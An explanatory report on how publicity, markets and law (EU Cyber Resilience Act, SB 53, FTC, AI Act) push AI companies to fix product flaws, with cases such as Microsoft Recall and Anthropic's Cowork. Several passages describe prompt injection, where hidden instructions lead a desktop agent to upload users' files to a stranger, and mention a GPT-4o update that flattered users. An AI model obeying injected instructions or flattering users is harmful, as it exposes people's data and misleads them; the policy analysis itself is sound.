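On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

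The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

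Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to help an outside evaluator, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because the information was inconvenient. Even a company with a binding safety commitment has to protect confidential information, though a company without one could use confidentiality as a pretext. The public evidence probably counts slightly against a binding commitment, with a likelihood ratio a little below 1, because a company that dislikes scrutiny is somewhat more likely to remove people who worked on outside scrutiny.

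Outsiders could learn much more from the rule and the messages in question. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if it had clearly forbidden the researchers to share that material and they shared it anyway. The researchers' account would be much stronger if they had permission, or if colleagues had shared similar material about less awkward subjects without punishment. An independent investigator could compare such cases without publishing the confidential details.

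The dismissals could also reduce how much outsiders learn in future, whichever account is right. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the firings have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If employees become more reluctant to talk to evaluators, METR and others will hear about fewer problems, and OpenAI's record may look better because less of it is visible.

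## Whether publicity and market pressure get flaws fixed

A company that cares only about money will still repair a flaw if it expects leaving the flaw open to cost more than the repair. Suppose the repair would take $200,000 of engineers' time and a public scandal would lose the company $2 million in sales. The company would then make the repair only if it thought the chance of a scandal was above 10%. A researcher who publishes the flaw raises that chance, so publication can get a flaw fixed even when the company's safety commitments would not.

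### Who can make a flaw expensive

A blog post puts little pressure on a vendor if only other researchers read it. Journalists can bring it to customers' attention and ask the company what it plans to do, so someone there has to come up with an answer. In the Cowork case, Anthropic reversed its rejection of Rehberger's report after he published it, and promised a fix after PromptArmor's demonstration.

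Customers can do more damage to a vendor. Large organizations often review a product's security before buying it, and they can reject it or ban its use, as Gartner advised companies to do with AI browsers. But this pressure works best when a safer product is available. Every coding agent that Rehberger reviewed in August 2025 had vulnerabilities, so a customer who switched vendors over a flaw would probably have ended up with a product that had a different one.

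Business customers may also pay for protection themselves. *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) linked software flaws discovered between 2006 and 2023 to the vendors and their corporate customers. Customers exposed to a flaw became more likely to hire a cybersecurity company. That may make the customer safer, but it doesn't cost the vendor anything.

Employees know more than customers do, and the most skilled are hard to replace. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his comments. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. But Coxon and Hubinger were worried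 about superintelligence. A prominent researcher seems unlikely to resign over a badly configured list of approved websites, so staff pressure probably does less to get ordinary product flaws fixed.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software vendors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They estimated that public disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

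If, for example, a vendor had a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw, half of its flaws would still be open after 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would be patched within 28 days.

The main difficulty with such studies is that the published flaws are not a random sample. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, re-examined data from the same researchers for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors patch those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concludes that vendors took 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws, or 63% longer in a later version of the model.

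But the blogger seems to have misread the results. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the average effect of private reporting is positive. If positive meant slower, the results would imply that vendors patch severe flaws more slowly than minor ones, the opposite of what Arora and colleagues found. Read the usual way, the results suggest that for flaws of average severity, private reports got faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. They therefore don't confirm that publicity speeds up repairs.

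Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patch flaws that threaten the confidentiality or integrity of data faster than flaws that threaten a system's availability. A flaw that lets an agent leak files would be in the first group. They also found that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure.

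More recent figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software and normally publishes them after 90 days, whether or not the vendor has fixed them. It reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. The deadline may have helped, but Project Zero had no comparison group without one, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway.

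None of these studies is about AI vendors. A company that runs its model on its own servers can often change the model without waiting for users to install anything, so it could fix flaws faster than a software vendor could in 2002. However, publicity can only lead companies to mitigate prompt injection, not fix it.

### What a flaw does to the share price

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved on a given day if nothing unusual had happened, then compare that with how the shares actually moved. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) applied this method to 147 announcements of flaws from newspapers and industry sources. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value. The loss was larger if the flaw was severe or the vendor had no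 patch ready.

Ottonello and Rizzo used newer data and found a smaller effect than Telang and Wattal did, with vendors' shares falling by 0.22% to 0.27% over the three days around the discovery of a flaw. One possible reason is that Telang and Wattal relied partly on newspapers, which tend to report the worst flaws. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* (Anwar, Khormali and colleagues, 2020) examined the effects by industry, using a database of 101,580 flaws. Vendors in some industries lost value even when the media paid little attention, while those in others lost nothing.

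For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.25% is $2.5 billion, which is far more than most repairs cost, but making the repair might not save the company that much. Investors react to news of the flaw and may sell even if the vendor has already fixed it. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reports that a researcher at the security firm McAfee found Microsoft's share price was routinely lower on the days it released patches. The dips were small and brief, but a vendor worried about its shares still has a reason to fix flaws quietly or keep them secret. The only clear reward for having a patch ready is avoiding the extra loss that Telang and Wattal found when there was no patch.

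Ottonello and Rizzo found that when attackers exploited a software flaw to break into a customer's systems, the customer's shares fell by 1.08% to 1.28%, at least four times the fall in the vendor's shares when the flaw was discovered. The comparison is rough because the events are different, but it suggests that much of the harm stays with the customer. The falls may also be temporary. Alejandro Hernández of the security firm IOActive found that security incidents rarely have a lasting effect on share prices, according to Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?*

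### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft's Recall feature is a good case for studying publicity because the company had announced its design and release date before the criticism began. On 3 May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella told all employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features. A US government review had recently called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" after hackers broke into American officials' email.

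Seventeen days later, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows computers that would go on sale on 18 June. Recall would take a picture of the screen every few seconds and use AI to make the pictures searchable, so that users could find a document or web page they half remembered. It would be on by default. Microsoft emphasized that the pictures would stay on the computer, but disclosed that Recall wouldn't hide passwords or account numbers in them.

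Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, tested Recall before its release and found that it saved the text from its screenshots in a database without encryption of its own. Windows encrypted the whole disk, which would protect a stolen laptop, but unlocked it when the user signed in. Any malicious program running in the user's account could then copy months of messages and passwords. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool, TotalRecall, that did this automatically.

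The criticism spread far beyond security blogs, and Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft about the feature. On 7 June the company said it had "heard a clear signal" and announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would also have to prove their identity with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and Microsoft would encrypt the database. On 13 June it dropped Recall from the launch and said volunteers would test it first. In September it described a more thorough redesign, which kept the encryption keys and the processing in an isolated part of memory and let users remove Recall completely. The general release came on 25 April 2025, more than ten months late.

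| Criticism in 2024 | What Microsoft changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Recall was on by default | Users have to turn it on | It can still record messages from people who never agreed to it |
| Malicious programs could read the database | Encryption, identity checks and isolated processing | A program may be able to read data after the user unlocks it |
| Recall saved passwords and card numbers | A filter that tries to leave them out | The filter misses some |

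Reporters at Tom's Hardware and The Register found gaps in the filter. In December 2024, for example, it missed card numbers typed into a text file. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, because Microsoft had given it no better way to keep private conversations out of Recall. In 2026 Hagenah released a new version of his tool, which waits for the user to unlock Recall and then takes the data from a less protected program that displays it. Microsoft replied that this didn't cross a security boundary.

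Publicity almost certainly caused some of the changes to Recall. Microsoft itself had chosen the default setting and the storage method, and it changed both within weeks of the announcement, after researchers criticized them. The company said it was responding to feedback. Microsoft was also under other pressures. Its president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about the company's security failures on the same day it postponed Recall, so the timing of the delay is weaker evidence of publicity's effect than the design changes are.

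The case also reflects badly on Nadella's instruction. Microsoft knew how Recall stored its data, and programs that steal Windows users' passwords had been common for years, so an internal review that followed the new rule should have caught the problem before the announcement. To its credit, Microsoft then pulled a headline feature from its launch and spent most of a year rebuilding it, and customers got a much safer product than the one planned for June.

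### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have their best chance to question a company when it wants to sell them shares. Anthropic filed for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), had to describe the risks to the business.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists risks that range from losing key staff to involvement in cyberattacks, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, so a long risk section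 is not necessarily a candid one. A customer would learn more from the number of reported flaws still open and the average time to repair them, but companies don't normally include such figures in a list of risks.

The filing is less reassuring about safety than Anthropic's public promises. In it, Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, "which could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons and, in some circumstances, to delay very capable models. If Anthropic always held a model back until its safeguards were ready, the main risk to investors from fast development would be delays. The warning about safety incidents suggests it may not always wait. That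 is consistent with the policy's weaker wording for cases where a careless competitor is level with Anthropic.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic withdrew a promise. Safeguards can turn out to be inadequate after a careful release, and a prospectus that guaranteed safety would have been misleading. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic missed a chance to make its commitment more credible. A company risks little by telling the public that safety comes first, but telling prospective shareholders how much profit they might lose for it could lower the share price.

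According to the filing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But that duty leaves its directors a lot of room for judgment and sets no deadline for fixing flaws.

Outside shareholders also have little power to enforce a promise. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so it can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic warned in its filing that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. Shareholders can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic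 to raise money. But the same structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to spend less on safety.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its views on AI safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. An investor could conclude from the filing either that safety is good for the business or that talking about it is a liability.

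Even a perfect prospectus would cover only losses to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. This is a sensible idea for product flaws, since the theft of someone's tax return may seriously harm that person without affecting the share price.

### What publicity misses

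Journalists prefer flaws they can explain in a sentence, such as a computer photographing everything its owner does or a new office assistant giving away files. The upload route in Claude's ordinary chat service attracted less attention than the same weakness in Cowork, and it was still open months after the first report. This is only one comparison, and one flaw may have been harder to fix, but it's what one would expect if companies fixed the most publicized flaws first. Engineers might then fix an embarrassing bug before a more dangerous one.

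Public attention also fades before flaws are fully fixed. Critics got Recall's default changed within days, but the filter's mistakes were still turning up more than a year later, when far fewer people were following the story. A vendor can exploit this by announcing a mitigation while the press is interested and postponing the harder repair.

Publicity can also get too much credit for a fix. Researchers often publish when a vendor is about to release a patch, and a vendor may already be working on a flaw when someone else reveals it. Knowing what the company had planned beforehand would help isolate the effect of publicity. Microsoft had announced its plan for Recall, so outsiders could compare that plan with what the company later did. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update amid public complaints, but it was also monitoring the model itself and might have acted without the complaints.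 Where no earlier plan is public, a company could show that it would have acted anyway by publishing the dated record of its repair work.

### Publishing before a fix exists

Vendors object that early publication helps attackers. Microsoft made this case in January 2015, after Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw when its 90-day deadline expired. Microsoft was due to release the patch two days later and had asked Google to wait. It complained that "what's right for Google is not always right for customers", who could do little with the information until the patch came out.

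*Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that vendors respond quickly to immediate disclosure, but that disclosure also increases the number of attacks, although they become less frequent over time.

Researchers reply that secrecy also harms customers, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and customers who haven't heard of it can't switch off the feature or remove their files. Without a credible threat of publication, a vendor can also take as long as it likes to fix the flaw. Mindgard waited more than six months for Cursor to fix a flaw before publishing. Rehberger published his Claude findings after Anthropic closed his report, when he had no reason to expect a fix.

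In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled disclosure as a choice by a public body that wants to minimize total harm. The body sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Because customers bear part of the harm, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society. The body can get a patch released sooner by shortening the period, but if the period is too short, attackers learn of the flaw while users are still unprotected. In the model, a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

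The best disclosure deadline for an AI product may differ from the usual 90 days. If the vendor can repair the flaw on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, which is a reason for a shorter deadline. But an attack on an agent may be a paragraph of plain English that anyone can copy, so publishing the exact wording before the flaw is fixed is riskier than publishing a general description. If nobody can fully fix the flaw, a patch may never come, so it makes more sense to set the deadline for a mitigation and a specific warning to users.

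Researchers can warn the public about a flaw before publishing its details. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product it affects and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires, while withholding the technical details. If researchers did the same for AI agents, customers could ask the vendor about the flaw or keep sensitive files away from the product, and attackers would learn much less than from a working demonstration.

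## What the law requires of a company that ships a known flaw

The most direct legal rule on known flaws is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires that software and connected devices reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This rule applies from 11 December 2027. Until then, companies that sell AI agents in Europe have a narrower duty under the Act to report flaws that attackers are already using. American law depends much more on what a company has said about itself, so the same release may be illegal for one company and legal for another that promised less.

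### What the Cyber Resilience Act will forbid

The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions", so companies don't have to remove every flaw. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* give the example of a phone whose password check an attacker can skip only by tampering with the device, for instance with a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this in practice.

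The Act doesn't specify when a company "knows" about a flaw. Under a March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a company may learn of one from a public database, prominent coverage in reliable media, a researcher's private report, or its own tests. The company then has a limited time to check whether the information is true and applies to its product.

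On that reading, the upload route would have become a known flaw once Anthropic had had time to check Rehberger's October 2025 report, probably well before Cowork launched.

The Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is non-binding and addresses flaws that a company finds just before a release. According to *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, the company may weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule. It must consider how severe the flaw is, how easily someone could exploit it and what harm would follow. A genuine reason to postpone the repair might be that a slightly later update would fix several flaws at once. Cost, commercial strategy and appetite for risk are not enough on their own, so a rival's launch the following week wouldn't by itself justify shipping the flaw.

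The Act allows companies to offer unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for as long as testing requires. They must also display a notice that it doesn't comply and won't be available for any purpose except testing. Calling a product a preview isn't enough to avoid the rule. A launch like the Cowork preview probably wouldn't qualify in 2028 without the notice and a time limit.

The rule applies when a company first puts a version on the market. Later downloads of the same version don't count as new releases, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If Anthropic offered an unchanged version of Cowork to more subscribers, as it may have done on 16 January, that alone wouldn't trigger the rule again. But Anthropic would have a continuing duty to deal with the flaw "without delay", in proportion to the risk. The Commission accepts that this may mean a patch, a workaround,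 or instructions for switching off a feature.

Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt until the company substantially modifies them. AI companies change their products so often that this exemption may not last long. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that even a security update can count as a substantial modification if it creates risks the company hadn't foreseen, for example by materially changing where data flows.

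The Act will also require companies to ship products with secure default settings, adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no reporting channel. After releasing a security update, companies will have to tell the public what they fixed, although they may delay this in justified cases so that users can install the update first. This rule would make a silent repair like the one Guan complained about harder to defend.

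Companies will also have to document the vulnerabilities they learn of, and national authorities can demand internal records when they need them to check compliance. An authority could therefore learn things about Cowork that outsiders couldn't, such as who saw Rehberger's report after 30 October and whether anyone decided to launch despite it.

### Agents, chatbots and prompt injection

The Act covers apps and browser extensions that people install, so it covers Cowork, which is an app on the user's computer. It doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website, unless the service supports the functions of a covered product.

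Cowork's model runs on Anthropic's servers, which probably count as part of the product too. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, sets out three conditions for a cloud service to count. It must process data at a distance, the product must lose at least one function without it, and the product's manufacturer must have developed the software or been responsible for its development. Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, and Anthropic built both. If a small company built a similar agent on Anthropic's model, the model would probably be an outside component, and the company would have to assess the model's risks.

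Claude usually falls outside the Act when someone uses it only in a browser, because the software runs remotely. If the same person installs the phone app, the Act covers the app and the parts of the service that the app needs. A regulator might therefore be able to act against a flaw in a chat service that has an app, but not against the same flaw in a service that has only a website.

The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection, though the Act doesn't mention it. Forkast, a trade publication, also reads the Act as covering prompt injection in AI agents. But every agent is susceptible to it, and every developer knows this. If that general weakness counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, nobody could legally sell an agent in Europe.

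A more workable reading would treat a specific route, such as Cowork's uploads to a stranger's account, as a vulnerability that the company must close before launch, and the model's general weakness as a risk that it must reduce by other means. The Commission's FAQs give this reading some support, because whether a flaw is exploitable depends partly on the protections around it. Orrick adds that if the available protections aren't enough, a company may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an agent, that could mean removing its ability to send data out.

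A general warning probably wouldn't be enough either. SCHUTZWERK reads the guidance to mean that a company can't use a vague disclaimer to pass an unresolved design problem to the customer. It gives the example of a company that tells customers to use a product only on trusted networks when it should have required a login. The same reasoning would apply to a company that tells office workers to watch for signs of prompt injection.

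The rule doesn't seem to cover harmful behaviour that occurs without an attacker, since an exploitable vulnerability needs an adversary. For example, OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users wouldn't have broken it. In another article, Forkast makes a similar argument about agents that drift from their goals.

### The duty to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, companies have had to tell European authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a covered product, including products that were already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. The 14-day period never starts if nobody finds a fix or a mitigation.

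The duty to report a flaw begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without permission. Addleshaw Goddard points out that a flaw isn't reportable just because it is serious. SCHUTZWERK reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that a published attack method isn't enough either. PromptArmor's demonstration against Cowork wouldn't have triggered this duty, because neither PromptArmor nor Rehberger reported a theft by real attackers.

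This leaves out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never seem to use, as well as any theft that nobody notices.

The public will also learn little from these reports. *Get Ready*, a guide by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, says that companies must inform affected users but that the authorities usually won't publish the notifications. The guide's list of fields on the form for reporting an exploited flaw includes the date when a mitigation became available but not the date when the company learned of the flaw. Even someone who obtained a completed form might therefore be unable to work out how long users were exposed to a flaw the company knew about.

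The reporting duty doesn't itself require a repair, though Werry and colleagues expect it to pressure companies to make one. The maximum fine for failing to report is the same as for shipping a known exploitable flaw. It is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €500 million. The authorities can also have a product withdrawn from the market, which a company might fear more than a fine.

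### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why they changed it.

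Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless statement could still break the law, because the exception requires both.

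The exception covers only statements. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI's belief that its wording was ambiguous could help it answer a charge of misleading the public, but good faith alone wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million each. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, and the publicity might hurt a company more than the penalty. But no company appears to have paid a penalty under the law yet.

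Most product flaws fall outside the law because of how it defines catastrophic risk. To qualify, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

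If attackers used one flaw in an agent to steal files from 100,000 people, who lost an average of $500 each, the total loss would be $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold. The developer could also argue that the agent was under human oversight because the attacker who wrote the hidden instructions was directing it. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but this theft wouldn't count as one.

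The law might still cover the flaw through the company's own framework, because a large developer has to follow what it wrote. OpenAI's promise of "consistent patching" might bring a known flaw under SB 53 if the *Preparedness Framework* is the document that counts under that law. But OpenAI now has a separate governance framework for its legal duties, and a company that does this can keep its more demanding promises in a voluntary document that the attorney general can't enforce.

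### False claims about security

American consumer-protection law is older and covers smaller harms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC's 2016 case against ASUS, a Taiwanese maker of computers and routers, resembles the disputes over AI agents. ASUS advertised its routers as protection against hackers. Some models let people plug in a hard drive and reach their files over the internet, but flaws in this feature exposed those files to strangers. The FTC alleged that ASUS had failed to fix security flaws promptly or warn customers about the risks, even after researchers reported problems. In February 2014, hackers got into more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS settled and agreed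 to maintain a security programme with independent audits for 20 years.

ASUS didn't pay a fine. The FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim, but a company that breaks a settlement can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The twenty years of audits in ASUS's settlement are also a burden, and more than SB 53 requires of a company that breaks its own framework.

A similar case against an AI company would depend on exactly what the company claimed. OpenAI told Atlas users that its safeguards wouldn't stop every attack, so it would be hard to show that it had promised complete protection. "Core to our mission" is probably too vague to count as a factual claim. The outcome is less certain for Anthropic's launch of Cowork. Anthropic disclosed the general danger but not the specific report, and the FTC could argue that a customer deciding whether to share a folder would have wanted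 to know about the report. Anthropic could reply that its advice to keep sensitive files away from Cowork already told customers what they needed to do.

A company that promises nothing about security is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC can still argue that the practice was unfair, but it must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose data had been taken. The judge let some of the deception claims proceed. The FTC can therefore pursue a company more easily over a known flaw that nobody has exploited if the company has made a false claim about its product.

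State attorneys general enforce similar laws and may act when the FTC doesn't, as some have over Grok.

### The EU's AI Act and its rules on compensation

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, including their resistance to attacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers.

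These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules cover an agent that leaks customers' files better than SB 53 does, but not very well. Systemic risk can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so a flaw that exposed millions of people's files might qualify, but the theft of a single tax return wouldn't. The duty to protect the model mainly concerns theft of the model or tampering with it, not the security of a customer's documents.

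None of these rules automatically compensates victims, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive will let people claim for harm from defective products, including software, without proving the manufacturer was at fault. According to Freshfields, the directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and a manufacturer can be responsible for a defect that persists because it failed to supply a security update. The directive also covers cloud software, so it applies to chatbots that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out.

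However, the directive may do little for a victim of file theft. It covers private data that a defect destroys or corrupts, so someone whose agent deleted the family photographs could have a claim. It leaves leaks to Europe's data-protection law, which that person would need to rely on if the agent had sent the photographs to a stranger instead.

### The White House accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

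Outside auditors could see internal records that the public can't, including reports of flaws, but the audits' usefulness will depend on what the companies ask the auditors to check. An audit limited to catastrophic risk could miss an agent that leaks files, and one that only confirmed that a reporting process existed could miss a valid report that had been lost in that process. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

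The accord carries no legal penalty of its own. But if a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, the FTC could treat that as a deceptive claim.

### One release under all of these rules

Suppose a large developer launches a desktop agent in Europe and the United States in January 2028. Three months earlier, a researcher had shown the company that hidden instructions could make the agent upload users' files to a stranger, and the company's engineers had confirmed that the attack worked. The company advertises that users' files stay private. Two weeks after the launch, criminals steal tax returns from 1,000 people. The table assumes the rules haven't changed by then and the model is large enough for all of them to apply.

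| Duty | Trigger in this case | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: launch without known exploitable flaws | The launch, three months after the report | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; withdrawal of the product |
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited flaws | Reliable evidence of the thefts | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
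| SB 53: follow the company's own framework | None, unless the framework covers product flaws | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| FTC Act: don't deceive consumers | The claim that files stay private | FTC | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
| AI Act: mitigate systemic risks | Probably none, because the theft is too small | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
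| White House accord: use outside auditors | None | Nobody | None |

In America, the company could reduce its legal risk most easily by deleting the advertisement, but that wouldn't help the people whose files were stolen. In Europe, it would have to deal with the flaw, though the duty in the first row wouldn't apply yet if it launched the same product in January 2027.

### Whether companies would stop looking for flaws

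A law that punishes companies only for flaws they know about gives them a reason not to look. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product has a serious flaw, which would cost €2 million to repair. A company that looks thoroughly expects to spend €600,000 on repairs. If it doesn't look, and an unrepaired flaw has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that costs €10 million, it expects to lose only €150,000 (0.3 × 0.05 × €10 million). A fine for shipping known flaws doesn't add to the €150,000, so the company still saves money by not looking.

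On its own, a rule against shipping known flaws would give companies a reason not to look for them, but the Cyber Resilience Act will also require companies to test their products regularly and accept reports of flaws from outsiders. If failing to test added an expected fine of €1 million, the expected cost of not testing would rise from €150,000 to €1.15 million, and testing would be cheaper. The new liability rules also weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer knew about the defect.

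The Act also protects companies from added liability for the "mere act of notification," although the flaw itself can still increase their liability. Without this protection, a lawyer might advise engineers not to investigate a suspicious upload too closely.

A subtler danger is that companies will keep looking for flaws but classify more of them as harmless. Google initially closed Mindgard's report about Antigravity as intended behaviour, and Anthropic first treated Rehberger's report as a model safety issue. These labels wouldn't settle the matter under the Act, because the legal test is whether an adversary could use the flaw in practice. But a national authority would have to reopen the question, and these authorities will also oversee a vast number of products besides AI agents.

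### Whether self-written rules reward vagueness

SB 53 makes precise promises legally riskier for a company than vague ones. Anthropic once missed a testing deadline by three days. If a company's framework contained that deadline today, missing it could be a violation. A competitor that had promised only "timely" testing could take another month with little risk. This gives companies a reason to publish frameworks that are hard to violate.

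Companies were already removing figures from their policies before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the only reason for vague wording. There is also a reasonable case for letting companies write their own rules, because legislators in 2025 didn't know which tests would be useful in 2027, and a fixed list could have forced companies to spend money on obsolete ones. SB 53 does specify the subjects a framework must cover, so a company can't leave out the difficult ones. It also requires companies to explain material changes, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly.

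The Cyber Resilience Act has vague wording too. "Without delay" sets no specific number of days, and a company can argue about what is appropriate to the risk. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the greater flexibility in the final guidance. But regulators and courts will decide what the Act requires, and a company can't make it less demanding by rewriting its own policy.

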